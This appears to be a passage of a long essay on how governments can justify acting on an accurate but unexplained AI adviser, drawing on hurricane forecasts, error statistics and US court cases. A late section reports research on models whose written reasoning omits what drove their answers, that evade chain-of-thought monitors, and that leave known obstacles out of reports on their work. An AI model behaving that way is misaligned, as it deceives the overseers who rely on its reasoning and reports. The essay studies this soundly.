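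| Forecast | 1 day ahead | 3 days ahead | 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's AI model | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |
| European physics model | 37.8 | 102.7 | 174.5 |
| American physics model | 46.0 | 128.6 | 362.3 |
| Official forecast | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 |

At three days, the AI model's error was 35% smaller than the European model's and 48% smaller than the American one's. It also beat the official forecast, whose authors could see its output while they worked. At five days, it had no advantage over the official forecast or the European model. Hogsett says the official forecast is more skilful than any single model, which is hard to reconcile with this table, though he may have a longer period in mind. The AI model's lead has since grown, and by early September 2026 it was beating the official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days, according to *The AI hurricane model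 that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), a report by the Miami television station Local 10.

Forecasters used such a record when predicting the path of Hurricane Melissa. On 25 October 2025, the AI models had the storm moving west or south-west, while the traditional ones had it drifting towards Jamaica. In *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025), the National Hurricane Center told the public that its forecast track gave credence to the AI models because they had performed best that season. The Center was openly giving a source reason for a forecast on which lives depended.

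The same bulletin also gave direct reasons. The storm had become better aligned and sat over water of 30–31°C. The forecaster held back where the model's record was the main support. About 40 of the DeepMind model's 50 runs showed Melissa reaching Category 5 (winds of at least 157 mph), but he wrote that he was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet" and predicted a peak of 155 mph. Three days later Melissa struck Jamaica as a Category 5 hurricane. His caution probably did little harm, because the bulletin was already telling Jamaicans to finish all their preparations that day. The port minister cannot take a similar middle course, because every epidemiologist she consults would tell her to do nothing.

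Forecasters also want consistency from one forecast to the next, which average error does not measure. Models can change their predictions sharply every six or twelve hours. The Hurricane Center gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because people can't plan an evacuation around a forecast that keeps moving. Local 10 reports that DeepMind's model had by far the lowest average error for Hurricane Lowell in September 2026, but its predictions shifted widely before settling on the right track. An adviser that recommended closing the port on Monday, opening it on Tuesday and closing it again on Wednesday would be very hard to follow, even if its forecasts were right on average.

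### The wooden wall

In book 7 of his *Histories*, Herodotus describes the Athenians debating advice from a source they trusted and could not question. With a Persian invasion coming, they consulted the oracle at Delphi, which told them to flee to the ends of the earth. Their envoys asked again, and the oracle answered that only a "wooden wall" would survive and that Salamis would bring death to "women's children". Back in Athens, some older citizens took the wall to be the old thorn hedge around the Acropolis. Others thought it meant ships, but the professional interpreters of oracles took the line about Salamis to foretell defeat at sea. Themistocles replied that the oracle would not have called Salamis "divine" if Athenians were going to die there. The assembly preferred his reading and voted to meet the Persians at sea.

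Hardly anyone in the story doubts the oracle. Its authority led people to trust it, as the 300 correct forecasts do at the port. But the oracle was vague enough for the assembly to argue about what to do, and Athens already had the new fleet that Themistocles had persuaded it to build. An instruction to close the port for ten days leaves nothing to interpret, so a democracy could debate it only by debating whether to trust the adviser.

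### What 300 forecasts can prove

Suppose that the adviser has the same chance, p, of being wrong on every forecast, and that one forecast's success does not affect another's. The chance of 300 correct forecasts in a row is then

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 trials without an error would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher error rate would make a perfect record even less likely, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts this bound at about 3/n after n trials without a failure, which here is 3/300, or 1%.

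An adviser that has been right 300 times in a row may still make mistakes. One that is wrong on average once in every 200 forecasts would have a 22% chance of such a record.

A 99% record also does not justify the minister in telling the legislature that she is 99% sure of the epidemic. Suppose that when every epidemiologist expects no epidemic, one comes anyway in one month out of a thousand. Over 100,000 such months, there would be 100 epidemics. Suppose the adviser catches them all but also raises a false alarm in 1% of the other 99,900 months, which is roughly the worst rate consistent with that record. It would then raise 100 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be right.

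That could still be enough. In an invented example, a ten-day closure costs $200m, an epidemic costs $5bn, and the closure would certainly prevent it. Closing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an epidemic is above 4%. If the chance is 9%, closing is worthwhile as long as it is at least 44% likely to work. A minister with only a source reason can therefore still make an argument that the public can check and dispute, including the $5bn and the 4%.

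The 300 checks do not support the 44% figure, because they never tested whether closures work. But the epidemiologists can estimate how well a port closure would keep out a disease that arrived by ship, even if they think this epidemic is very unlikely. The adviser's record would then have to support only the forecast. This works only if the adviser says how the disease would arrive, because closing a port does nothing to stop one that comes by air.

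### Which forecasts to count

These calculations treat all 300 forecasts as alike. Suppose 288 of them correctly predicted no outbreak. A machine that always printed "no outbreak" would have got those right too. Suppose also that only three of the twelve real alarms contradicted expert opinion, and that none of the 300 forecasts came with a recommendation to close a port. The rule of three is too rough for such small numbers, so the table uses the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

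| Past outputs that count | Number, all correct | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts | 300 | 1% |
| Forecasts of an outbreak | 12 | 22% |
| Forecasts of an outbreak that experts did not expect | 3 | 63% |
| Recommendations to close a port | 0 | 100% |

The third row is probably too pessimistic. If experts gave each of those three outbreaks a one-in-a-thousand chance, hardly anyone could have predicted all three by luck. But the last row is accurate. Opponents of the closure would say that the adviser has never done this before, the minister would say that it has been right 300 times, and the log would support both claims.

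There is good reason to worry about unusual cases in particular. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three leading AI weather models, trained on weather from 1979 to 2017, with the European Centre's physics-based model. In tests on the weather of 2020, most of the AI models beat the physics model at forecasting temperature, and all of them beat it on wind speed. Zhang and colleagues then looked only at places and times where the weather broke the records in the training data. These included 162,751 heat records and tens of thousands of records for cold and wind. On these, the physics model was more accurate at almost every lead time. The AI models behaved as if their forecasts had a soft cap, underestimating the weather more the further it went beyond the old record.

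The study covered models from before the 2025 hurricane season, and it mentions that one of them predicted the unprecedented 2024 rain in Dubai well. It still shows that a system can be more accurate than its rivals on average and less accurate on the cases that matter most. The port adviser's average hides the same risk, because an epidemic that no expert expects is likely to be unlike the outbreaks in the adviser's training data. Zhang and colleagues also found that the AI models tended to go wrong on the same events, so a second adviser's agreement might add little if both had learned from the same data.

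### Why strategic advice is hard to test

The Hurricane Center issued 240 forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025 and 298 for the eastern Pacific, and could compare each one with the storm's path within days. Governments make strategic decisions far less often. If a country faced one decision a year about closing a port, the adviser would need 29 years without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that its error rate was below 10%. Its developer would have replaced it many times by then, and the record of an old version is only weak evidence about a new one. People may also argue for decades about whether advice on joining an alliance or reforming pensions was good.

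Acting on the advice can also make it harder to check. If the government closes a port to stop an epidemic and no epidemic follows, it will be unclear from the record whether the closure worked or the alarm was false. Hurricane forecasters can still check their forecasts after an evacuation, because evacuating a coast does not change the storm's track. The adviser's 300 successes must therefore come mostly from forecasts that nobody acted on, and the government will learn much less from the adviser's alarms once it starts to follow them.

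A government could recover some of this evidence by watching neighbouring countries that received the same warning and kept their ports open. It could also test cheaper measures, for instance by quarantining the crews of ships chosen by lot. It could test every crew in the harbour on the first day of a closure, since a source reason too weak to justify ten days of closure may easily justify one day of looking for a direct reason.

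### Debating the rule beforehand

Advance authorisation would move the public debate to before the emergency. A legislature would examine a tested adviser and set the conditions under which the government may act on its recommendations. When an alarm came, the minister would defend the closure by saying that it met those conditions, which the legislature would already have defended.

For the port, such a law could specify the version of the adviser, who tests it, and how often. It might allow closures only for a forecast above a stated probability, for up to ten days and no more than once in two years. Dockworkers would be compensated automatically. The law could require officials to start testing crews at once and to reopen the port if they found nothing by a fixed day. It could expire after three years unless the legislature renewed it. The law would permit the closure but not require it,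 so the minister could still refuse.

Legislators could then give the public reasons for all of this without knowing why any forecast is right. They could publish how many closures the rule would have produced over the past twenty years, how many would have been false alarms, and what each would have cost. They could argue about whether one true alarm in ten is good enough. Importers and dockworkers could take part in the debate before anyone knew whose ships or wages the next closure would affect, which should make the bargain fairer.

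Aid agencies already work in a similar way. In July 2020, before floods in Bangladesh peaked, the United Nations released about $5m to help people prepare, because forecasts had reached a trigger that the agencies had agreed on beforehand. This is an easy case, since few people object to receiving aid for a flood that turns out to be mild, and hydrologists can explain a flood forecast. Nobody has tried this with a rule that imposes heavy burdens on people because of a forecast that no one can explain.

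Interest rates are a well-known example of a decision that elected politicians have handed to someone else. Parliament gave the Bank of England control over them by statute in 1998. The government sets the inflation target, now 2%, and a nine-member committee at the Bank votes on the rate. Supporters of delegation argue that politicians would be tempted to cut rates before elections. Here too, the legislature justified a rule about who decides rather than any particular rate.

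But the Bank still gives direct reasons for each decision. Its published minutes show how each member voted and what they thought about wages, energy prices and growth. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must write an open letter to the chancellor explaining why. Other economists can criticise this reasoning the same afternoon. The Bank's authority also does not depend on a record of being right. Parliament did not take the power back when British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022. The AI adviser, by contrast, would have a superb record but no published reasoning. Central banks therefore show that a legislature can justify a delegation in advance, but not that people would accept one without continuing explanations.

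Advance authorisation also works only for decisions that a legislature can foresee. It suits recurring threats such as epidemics, floods and bank runs, where officials can test an adviser against many past cases and agree on the remedy. It would not work for a recommendation to abandon an ally or strike first in a crisis, because describing the case in advance would alarm the ally or warn the enemy, and officials would have no similar past decisions on which to test the adviser.

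A published trigger is also easier to abuse. A hostile government that knew which forecast would close the country's main port could try to feed the adviser false data about sick sailors. Keeping the trigger secret would make this harder, but then the public could not debate the rule. If a closed committee debated it instead, the dockworkers would have to trust the committee as well as the machine.

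## How courts review decisions that rest on an unexplained system

Without a law of that kind, a judge might be the first outsider to weigh the adviser's record. Suppose an American health agency orders the closure and the importers sue. The agency's lawyers can't tell the court why an epidemic is coming, so they hand over the log of 300 forecasts. Premise 3 holds in American law only if the judge must treat that log as no explanation at all.

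Legal scholars have argued about this for years because federal agencies already use AI for smaller jobs. *Machine Rulemaking*, a 2025 student note in the Harvard Law Review, cites a 2020 report that found 157 uses in 64 agencies. Writers on the subject call a direct reason, such as sick sailors on a particular ship, a first-order reason. Information about how people built and tested a system, such as the log, is second-order evidence.

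### Explaining the system instead of the forecast

The law professor Cary Coglianese and David Lehr gave the best-known defence of second-order evidence in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019). They argue that opacity should not stop officials from using these systems, because an agency can disclose what it designed a system to predict, which data it used and how the system did in tests without explaining individual outputs.

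In Coglianese and Lehr's view, an agency has made the rational connection that *State Farm* requires if it built a system carefully, made sure it used the relevant factors, and found it accurate. The engineers may not know how one input changed one forecast, but they can describe almost every choice they made in building the system. Coglianese and Lehr add that the Administrative Procedure Act has never required anyone to look inside an official's mind, which is close to Slosser's point about European law.

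Cameron Averill, who wrote about the same problem in 2024, thinks at least some systems should survive review. According to *Machine Rulemaking*, he would also let agencies offer "systemic reasons", their reasons for using a system at all. For example, a health agency might say that outbreaks spread faster than its committees can meet.

This approach suits the port agency because the agency can provide what it requires. The file would be mostly about the system, with almost nothing about the epidemic itself. It could describe the outbreak data, the 300 checks, and why the agency expects the system to work as well this month as it did last month. It would also need a few pages on why the agency believed the adviser over its own epidemiologists.

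### Deference to predictions

Judges also defer more to agencies on technical questions. The leading case is *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear plants, had to estimate the environmental effects of the plants' fuel, and it assumed that certain wastes would never leak from permanent storage. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the assumption even though the Commission admitted it was very uncertain. The Court held that a court "must generally be at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise at the frontiers of science.

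Judges defer partly because they know less about nuclear waste than the Commission does, and partly because sometimes nobody knows the answer and the agency has to decide anyway. The Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule, who developed this argument with Jacob Gersen, calls it "pathological" to demand first-order reasons in such cases. Suppose an agency must set a limit for a new chemical by June and its studies conflict. It may be unable to say why 40 parts per million is better than 50, but it would be irrational to set no limit just because of that.

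The port agency also has to choose, since leaving the port open is a decision too. But in the nuclear case nobody could verify what would happen over such a long period, whereas at the port the epidemiologists think they know that no epidemic is coming. The agency can claim to be uncertain only if the adviser's record has already given it grounds to doubt the epidemiologists. So even under Vermeule's argument, the agency still has to defend that record.

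In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), a dispute about a dam, the Supreme Court held that when specialists disagree, an agency may rely on "the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts". This case would also be hard for the agency at the port to use, because its own experts' opinions would support the importers.

*Machine Rulemaking* questions whether an agency deserves special deference when it decides to trust a model. A health agency knows about disease, but whether engineers trained and tested a system well is a question of computer science. The agency may still know more about it than a judge does, but the note argues that this matters only if the judge's job is to look for mistakes herself. If her job is to make sure the agency has answered its critics, the agency's inexperience makes the critics more important, because a computer scientist who submits a comment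 may know more than the officials. At the port, nobody would have submitted a comment, because the agency would have used the emergency exception to skip the comment period.

A judge can also usually understand what she is deferring to. In *Alaska v. Lubchenco* (2011), a federal court reviewed a government model of the shrinking beluga whale population in Cook Inlet, Alaska. The mathematics was complicated, but each variable stood for something in the world, such as the number of belugas that killer whales eat, so the judge could ask whether the assumptions were sensible. The dispute in *Baltimore Gas* centred on one assumption about leaks that anyone could understand. According to the note, lawyers in a case about a machine-learning model might end up arguing about which optimisation algorithm the engineers should have used in training.

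That difference is real, but the note probably overstates the difficulty of the judge's task. She doesn't need to understand the training to ask how many alarms the system raised, how many proved correct and who checked. American trial judges already consider the known error rate of a scientific technique when they decide whether a jury may hear evidence based on it. The more serious difficulty is that the port agency would be asking for deference to a view it can't state, whereas in both *Baltimore Gas* and *Lubchenco* the court deferred to a view about the world that the agency had stated.

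### A well-designed system with a bad output

*Machine Rulemaking* applies Coglianese and Lehr's argument to three hypothetical rules. In the easiest to defend, a system used by the Securities and Exchange Commission finds that companies making short-term loans of securities are unusually likely to break the Commission's rules. Officials confirm this against past enforcement cases and require those companies to disclose more. They used the system only to decide what to investigate, so a court can review the rule like any other.

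The rule closest to the port case comes from the Food and Drug Administration. Its system learns from reports of side effects and predicts that drugs are extremely likely to harm children if they are taken by mouth, have a certain chemical structure, and contain certain ingredients. Officials don't know why the combination is dangerous and can't confirm the prediction from past data. But the system has done very well in tests, so the agency requires extra testing and disclosure for any drug with all three features.

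The note concludes that the agency could probably satisfy a court formally by showing that it had designed and tested the system sensibly, but objects that such a system can still give a bad answer. Amazon spent years on a system to pick the best job applicants, and it learned to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's". Amazon's engineers could see that something was wrong, but if a system gradually became worse at predicting the side effects of unapproved drugs, officials might not notice for a long time.

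The drug rule is still easier to defend than the port closure. It describes a pattern that anyone can look for in later drugs, and it orders tests that would show whether the pattern is real. The nearest equivalent at the port would be an order to test every crew.

### Factors that Congress excluded

Arvind Salem, an intern at the Center for Progressive Reform, argues in The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* that an agency using an opaque system cannot know whether it has relied on factors that Congress excluded. Relying on such factors is one of the failures listed in *State Farm*. In his view, if the system considered an improper factor and the agency followed its advice, the agency relied on that factor too. *Machine Rulemaking* gives the example of a statute that lists three factors. Officials could feed the system data on all three and still not know whether it had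 given 99.99% of the weight to two of them, or had inferred a forbidden fourth factor from the data.

Salem thinks the problem is worse when agencies buy their systems, as they often do. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that more than half of the agencies it selected for a study mainly bought generative AI products and services instead of developing their own. Vendors' licence terms often keep the training data secret. These data can include racist social media posts, which an official could not lawfully base a decision on.

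Human officials can hide improper reasons as well. The Clean Air Act forbids the Environmental Protection Agency to consider costs when it sets national air quality standards, but nobody can be sure that its staff never think about them. Courts therefore check that the agency followed procedures that encourage reasoned decisions. Salem would not extend the same tolerance to AI, because government can do without it but not without people. Officials also swear an oath and have whistleblower protection. *Machine Rulemaking* adds that officials know they may have to explain themselves. An official who was delaying disability claims only from people called Daniel would also realise that something had gone wrong.

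Salem's claim that agencies can do without AI is weakest when a system is much better than people, because people could die if an agency refused to use it. His argument also doesn't distinguish between two ways of considering a factor. Suppose the law allows the port agency to consider only public health. The adviser might use freight prices to work out which ships are on their way, which treats the prices as evidence about the disease. Or it might recommend ten days instead of fourteen to limit the loss of trade, which balances trade against lives in a way that Congress did not authorise. A court could reasonably allow the first and forbid the second, but nobody could tell the judge which the adviser had done.

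### Stricter review, and review that continues

In *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, the lawyers Orbea and Froude would have courts look harder at an agency's AI-assisted decision based on three factors. Scrutiny would increase when Congress has left the agency many value judgements to make, when the AI did substantive work such as drafting a rule or producing the analysis, and when the decision affects people's rights or safety. They would relax it when an agency's experts use AI to summarise documents or find facts, because a person can check the results. They intend the factors as rough guides for judges to weigh together.

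A judge would look hard at the port closure on all three factors. The agency would be using a broad power over public health, the adviser would have supplied the central finding, and a mistake in either direction could do great harm. Orbea and Froude, who work for the legal group Democracy Forward, base much of their case on the faults of current language models, such as stating falsehoods confidently. They concede that progress could remove some of these concerns. A record of 300 correct forecasts would already address part of their case, but not the part about value judgements.

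*Machine Rulemaking* proposes changing when review happens, because American law mostly examines an agency's reasoning at the time of the decision, while a system's faults often appear later. Agencies would report every year on the models they use, including error rates and strange outputs, and the public could sue over an agency's decision to keep using a model. Congress could enact this. Without legislation, people could request such reports in their comments on a proposed rule, or petition the agency to repeal the rule once the model starts to fail, though according to the note, courts rarely overturn refusals of such petitions.

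Annual reports would come too late to help the importers in a ten-day closure. They would be more useful if the adviser were used for years, since a judge reviewing the fifth closure could see what happened after the first four. But a successful closure prevents the harm that would have shown it was needed, so the reports would lack that evidence.

### The humanities grants case

In May 2026 a federal court in New York ruled on a case in which officials had let a chatbot supply their reasons. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) reviewed the largest mass cancellation of grants in the history of the endowment, a federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives. The government had ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100m in early April 2025. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven individual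 grant-holders sued.

President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI). The endowment's staff rated the grants made since January 2021 as having a high, medium, low or no connection with such subjects. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh then took over from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created to cut spending. Both men were in their twenties and had never administered grants.

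Fox took the grants that the staff had marked as unconnected, pasted each one's short description from their spreadsheet into ChatGPT, and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in fewer than 120 characters, starting with yes or no, followed by a brief explanation. He didn't define DEI and later admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither man read the grant applications.

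ChatGPT answered yes for a project to digitise recordings of Boston Pops concerts, because sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promoted diversity. It also answered yes for an edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome, a history of how plastics companies influenced city building codes, and a film about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust. DOGE listed 1,477 grants for cancellation, and only about 40 grants made under President Biden survived.

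Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman, did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. He wrote to Fox that grants should continue where the stated rationale showed no connection with DEI, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff then wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them.

In court, the government first produced 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. McMahon ruled in December 2025 that a court needs everything the decision-makers directly or indirectly considered. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, including the first evidence of how DOGE had used AI.

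The government also argued that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon compared this to the excuse that the devil made someone do it, and held that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, and the government could not name one case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT and spared a grant. She added that lawyers who file AI-invented citations could make the same excuse, but that most accept their punishment.

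She decided the case on three grounds. DOGE had no legal authority to end the grants, because Congress had given that power to the endowment's chairperson and an executive order could not transfer it. The terminations violated the First Amendment, because the government had withdrawn money from private speakers over views it associated with DEI. They also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, which the plaintiffs had invoked because DOGE chose which grants to end by characteristics such as race and sex. She permanently blocked the government from enforcing the terminations, as Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) reports.

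McMahon did not decide whether the terminations were arbitrary and capricious. The Supreme Court's emergency orders in 2025 had suggested that trial courts like hers may lack the power to hear such claims about cancelled grants, and the plaintiffs who brought the claim conceded as much. They would also have gained nothing more by winning on it. So the ruling leaves open whether an agency can satisfy the arbitrary-and-capricious test by relying on a system it cannot explain.

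The case would have been a poor test of how courts review unexplained systems, because ChatGPT gave a reason for every answer, though often a bad one. Nobody had checked its accuracy, and nobody could have, since Fox had not said what he was asking it to detect. McMahon held that it made no difference whether the classifications were coherent, because the government may not withdraw grants over their viewpoint. The terminations would have been just as unlawful if a perfectly accurate system or a team of careful human readers had identified those viewpoints.

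Parts of the ruling do bear on the port, though a trial court's decision does not bind other judges. Under the ruling, the agency would have to answer for the adviser's forecast as if it had made the forecast itself. It would also have to put the AI material in the record. This fits Coglianese and Lehr's view of what agencies should disclose, but the ruling doesn't establish that disclosure is enough.

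McDonald claimed in his testimony that he had been "the final decider", but he couldn't say why DOGE had kept certain grants and cancelled others. McMahon treated this as evidence that he had not made the decision. Importers could make the same argument about an agency head who signed the closure but couldn't explain it. She could answer that McDonald had tried to save grants and DOGE had overruled him, whereas nobody stopped her from refusing the advice. That answer would be much weaker if she had signed every recommendation the adviser ever made. The importers could then argue that a machine was using a power that Congress had given to her, without having to show that the forecast was unreasonable.

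### The closure before a judge

Under Coglianese and Lehr's approach, the judge would accept the log as evidence and ask how well it supports this particular order. The importers would point out how little of the log concerns cases like this one, and the agency would have to explain why the earlier successes were still relevant. Disagreement from the agency's own epidemiologists would not automatically defeat the order, because agencies often have to choose between conflicting evidence. But the agency would have to answer their specific objections, and it could not use the log to do that.

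The agency would also have to defend its choice of remedy, and the log would not help it do so. Its staff could explain in ordinary terms why testing the crews or holding ships offshore would fail if the epidemic were real. They would need to have done so before signing, because under *Chenery* a court judges the agency by the reasons it gave at the time. A court could therefore accept the forecast and still rule against the agency for never explaining why it closed the whole port.

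Under Salem's approach, the agency would probably lose at the start, because it could not show that the adviser had ignored every factor Congress excluded. It could offer partial evidence, such as a test showing that the forecast stayed the same when the nationality of the crews in the data was changed, but no set of tests could rule out every improper factor. Applied strictly, this standard would stop agencies from acting on any opaque system, however accurate, and would treat a tested forecaster no better than Fox's chatbot. That seems too strict, because courts have never asked agencies to prove that no improper thought influenced a human expert. *Baltimore Gas* also shows that courts will accept a prediction nobody can verify, as long as the agency is candid about how uncertain it is.

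Premise 3 is therefore doubtful as a claim about American law. A good record could probably count as part of an agency's explanation, at least when it covers similar cases. It is unlikely to be a sufficient explanation for closing the port, because the system's record covers few alarms that contradict the experts and because cheaper measures are available.

The judge's decision in the first week might not depend much on any of this. To decide whether to suspend the order temporarily, she has to weigh the harm to each side and the public interest as well as who is likely to win. Importers lose money if she wrongly keeps the port closed, but people may die if she wrongly opens it, and the only forecaster with a perfect record predicts that they will. She might leave the closure in place and order the agency to report on its crew tests within three days. American courts also sometimes send a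 badly explained decision back to an agency and leave it in force while the agency writes a better explanation, though a ten-day closure would be over before the agency had finished.

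## Reasons supplied by the adviser or invented afterwards

An agency that expects a judge to find the log too thin would probably ask the adviser why the port should close. If the answer contains facts that other people can check, premise 2 fails in this case, because the advice had a reason that could be stated. If the answer only sounds convincing, the minister can repeat it in the legislature but still doesn't know whether it is true.

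### Whether a better forecaster could also explain

A system that forecasts epidemics better than any expert might also be better than any expert at showing why one is coming. It would only have to find evidence that an epidemiologist would accept, not retrace its own calculations. The minister could ask it which test, done tomorrow, would change the chief medical officer's mind. If it names a ship and the crew's blood tests come back positive, the minister has a direct reason for the closure, even if the forecast originally depended on the price of freight rather than on that ship.

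Premise 2 therefore depends on cases where no such evidence exists, or where nobody can find it in time. Chess offers an extreme example. Computers have worked out the best play in every position with seven or fewer pieces. In one of these positions, the stronger side can force checkmate in 549 moves, but no human player can explain the purpose of most of them. A forecast might be similar if it rested on thousands of faint signals, such as small changes in pharmacy sales and ferry bookings across dozens of cities, each of which an expert would be right to ignore. The minister could publish every signal without giving anyone a reason they could assess.

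Nobody knows how common such cases will be, but one experiment measured how much accuracy a model loses when its reasons must be checkable. In 2024 researchers at OpenAI trained a model to solve school maths problems in a way that a weaker model could check. Its accuracy improved only about half as much as when they trained it for correct answers alone. But people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when they judged solutions from the model trained only for correctness.

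School maths is an easy test because every correct answer has a short explanation. A forecast built on faint signals could lose much more accuracy. But the minister doesn't need one system to both make the forecast and explain it. She could take the forecast from the most accurate system available and have a second one search for evidence for or against it. The search might fail, but it would not make the forecast any worse.

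### Whether the stated reasoning is the real one

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If that text were a faithful explanation, the minister's staff could read it to see what the recommendation depended on.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by planting a cause and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2025 a team at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured option A, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it in 39%. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer with no mention of the hint that changed it.

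Unlike those questions, the 200 moral dilemmas in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) have no right answers, which makes them more like the choice between lost wages and lost lives. The researchers compared the reasoning that nine models produced before a verdict with the justification they gave a reader afterwards. For every model they could compare, the two texts used different types of argument in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. A model might, for instance, reason from consequences and then defend its verdict by citing a rule. The researchers also put critical questions to the models about both texts, and the reasoning held up better than the justification in every case.

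This kind of mismatch does not prove deceit. People often make a decision for one reason and defend it with another that they also believe. The study also relied on another AI model to sort the arguments into types. The researchers could not score GPT-5.4's reasoning because OpenAI encrypts it, and for Claude and Gemini they had only summaries, which earlier work had found can be inaccurate. A minister who buys her adviser from one of these companies may have the same limited access to its reasoning.

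Newer models seem to be getting worse in this respect. The Stack quotes OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, meaning how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its chain of thought. OpenAI says that the evidence comes largely from tests in which its staff told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. According to the company's card for a later version, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that model is even better at evading monitors in some tests and more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. The omissions would worry a minister more, because the opposition may raise an obstacle that her briefing left out.

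In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and his colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how much a model can do without writing its reasoning down, and how far it can control what it writes. Better basic training and some design changes increase what a model can do without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) can increase its control over what it writes. They call both measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that more intelligent systems will be harder to monitor by reading their written reasoning.

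How much this matters to the minister depends on what she is asking about. Her staff can check a claim about a sick sailor whatever produced it, but not a claim about how the adviser weighed the dockworkers' wages, because the only evidence is the adviser's own account. Relins and Birks (2026) make a related point about the police in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. They argue that engineers can vary the inputs of a narrow tool that scores one kind of risk and see which ones drive the score, but that general-purpose chatbots give officers fluent rationalisations that supply "only the appearance of explanation".

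Premise 2 is therefore doubtful as a prediction that the minister will have nothing to say. She will probably have several reasons within minutes, some of them true, but will need time and staff to find out which. This also casts doubt on premise 4, that no other acceptable reason is available, at least if listeners will accept a false one.

### What honesty costs

Suppose the minister has three options. Closing the port is worth 100 to the country, but she has no reason for it that others could examine, and her listeners won't accept the adviser's record as one. Screening every ship is worth 70, and she can give a good public reason for it, because even epidemiologists who expect no epidemic agree that testing crews is cheap and sometimes finds an infection. Doing nothing is worth 0.

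| How the minister behaves | What she does | Value | What the public hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives only true reasons | Screens ships | 70 | The real reason |
| Asks the adviser only for advice she can defend | Screens ships | 70 | The real reason |
| Invents a reason | Closes the port | 100 | A false reason |

A minister who gives only true reasons loses 30 points, not 100. The loss is the difference in value between the best option and the best option that has a true public reason, so it depends on the alternatives. For a disease that tests can't detect in the first eight days, screening might be worth only 5 points, and the minister would lose 95. If one decision in five had such a gap, and the gaps averaged 30 points, the government would lose an average of 6 points per decision. That is a real handicap, but much smaller than the claim that leaders will fail to act on the best advice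 suggests.

The minister who asks only for defensible advice ends up with the same option, worth 70, but she never learns about the closure, worth 100. She is therefore not tempted to lie about the reason for the closure, but she also has no chance to look for a true one. A later inquiry could not find out how much had been lost this way, because nobody would have a record of the better options. She would also have to word the request carefully. If she asked for the option that was easiest to defend, the adviser might suggest turning away ships from an unpopular country, which could be worth 20 and win more public approval than screening.

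The figure of 100 for the minister who lies is too high. She has to say something specific enough to justify ten days, for example that ships from three named ports carry the disease. Hospitals would then prepare for the wrong patients, and ships from everywhere else might slip into smaller harbours that nobody was watching. She might also get caught. If exposure would cost the country 200, because people would ignore the next genuine warning, lying beats screening only when

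100 − 200p > 70

where p is the chance of exposure. She would need to think that chance below 15%. This sum leaves out the wrong done to the dockworkers, who would lose their wages without ever getting to argue about the actual grounds.

### Contrived reasons in court

A false reason of this kind, which the official states but did not act on, is called a pretext. The leading American case is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

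The Supreme Court found that the evidence before Ross could support his choice, so an honest secretary might have made the same decision for the same stated reason. But the documents showed that he had wanted the question since shortly after taking office, that his staff had looked for another department to request it, and that the Justice Department did so only after he contacted the attorney general himself. By five votes to four, the Court held that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the law requires agencies to give reasons so that courts and the public can scrutinise them, and that accepting contrived reasons would defeat that purpose.

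If the health agency closed the port because of the adviser's forecast and then cited a general concern about foreign influenza, its order would be open to the same objection. But the importers would have to prove that this concern was not the real reason, and the census case shows how hard that can be. Courts normally review an agency's decision on the file the agency puts together, and they let challengers question officials about their motives only after a strong showing of bad faith. Even with more than 12,000 pages of additional documents, the challengers in the census case did not win until 15 months after Ross's announcement. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason.

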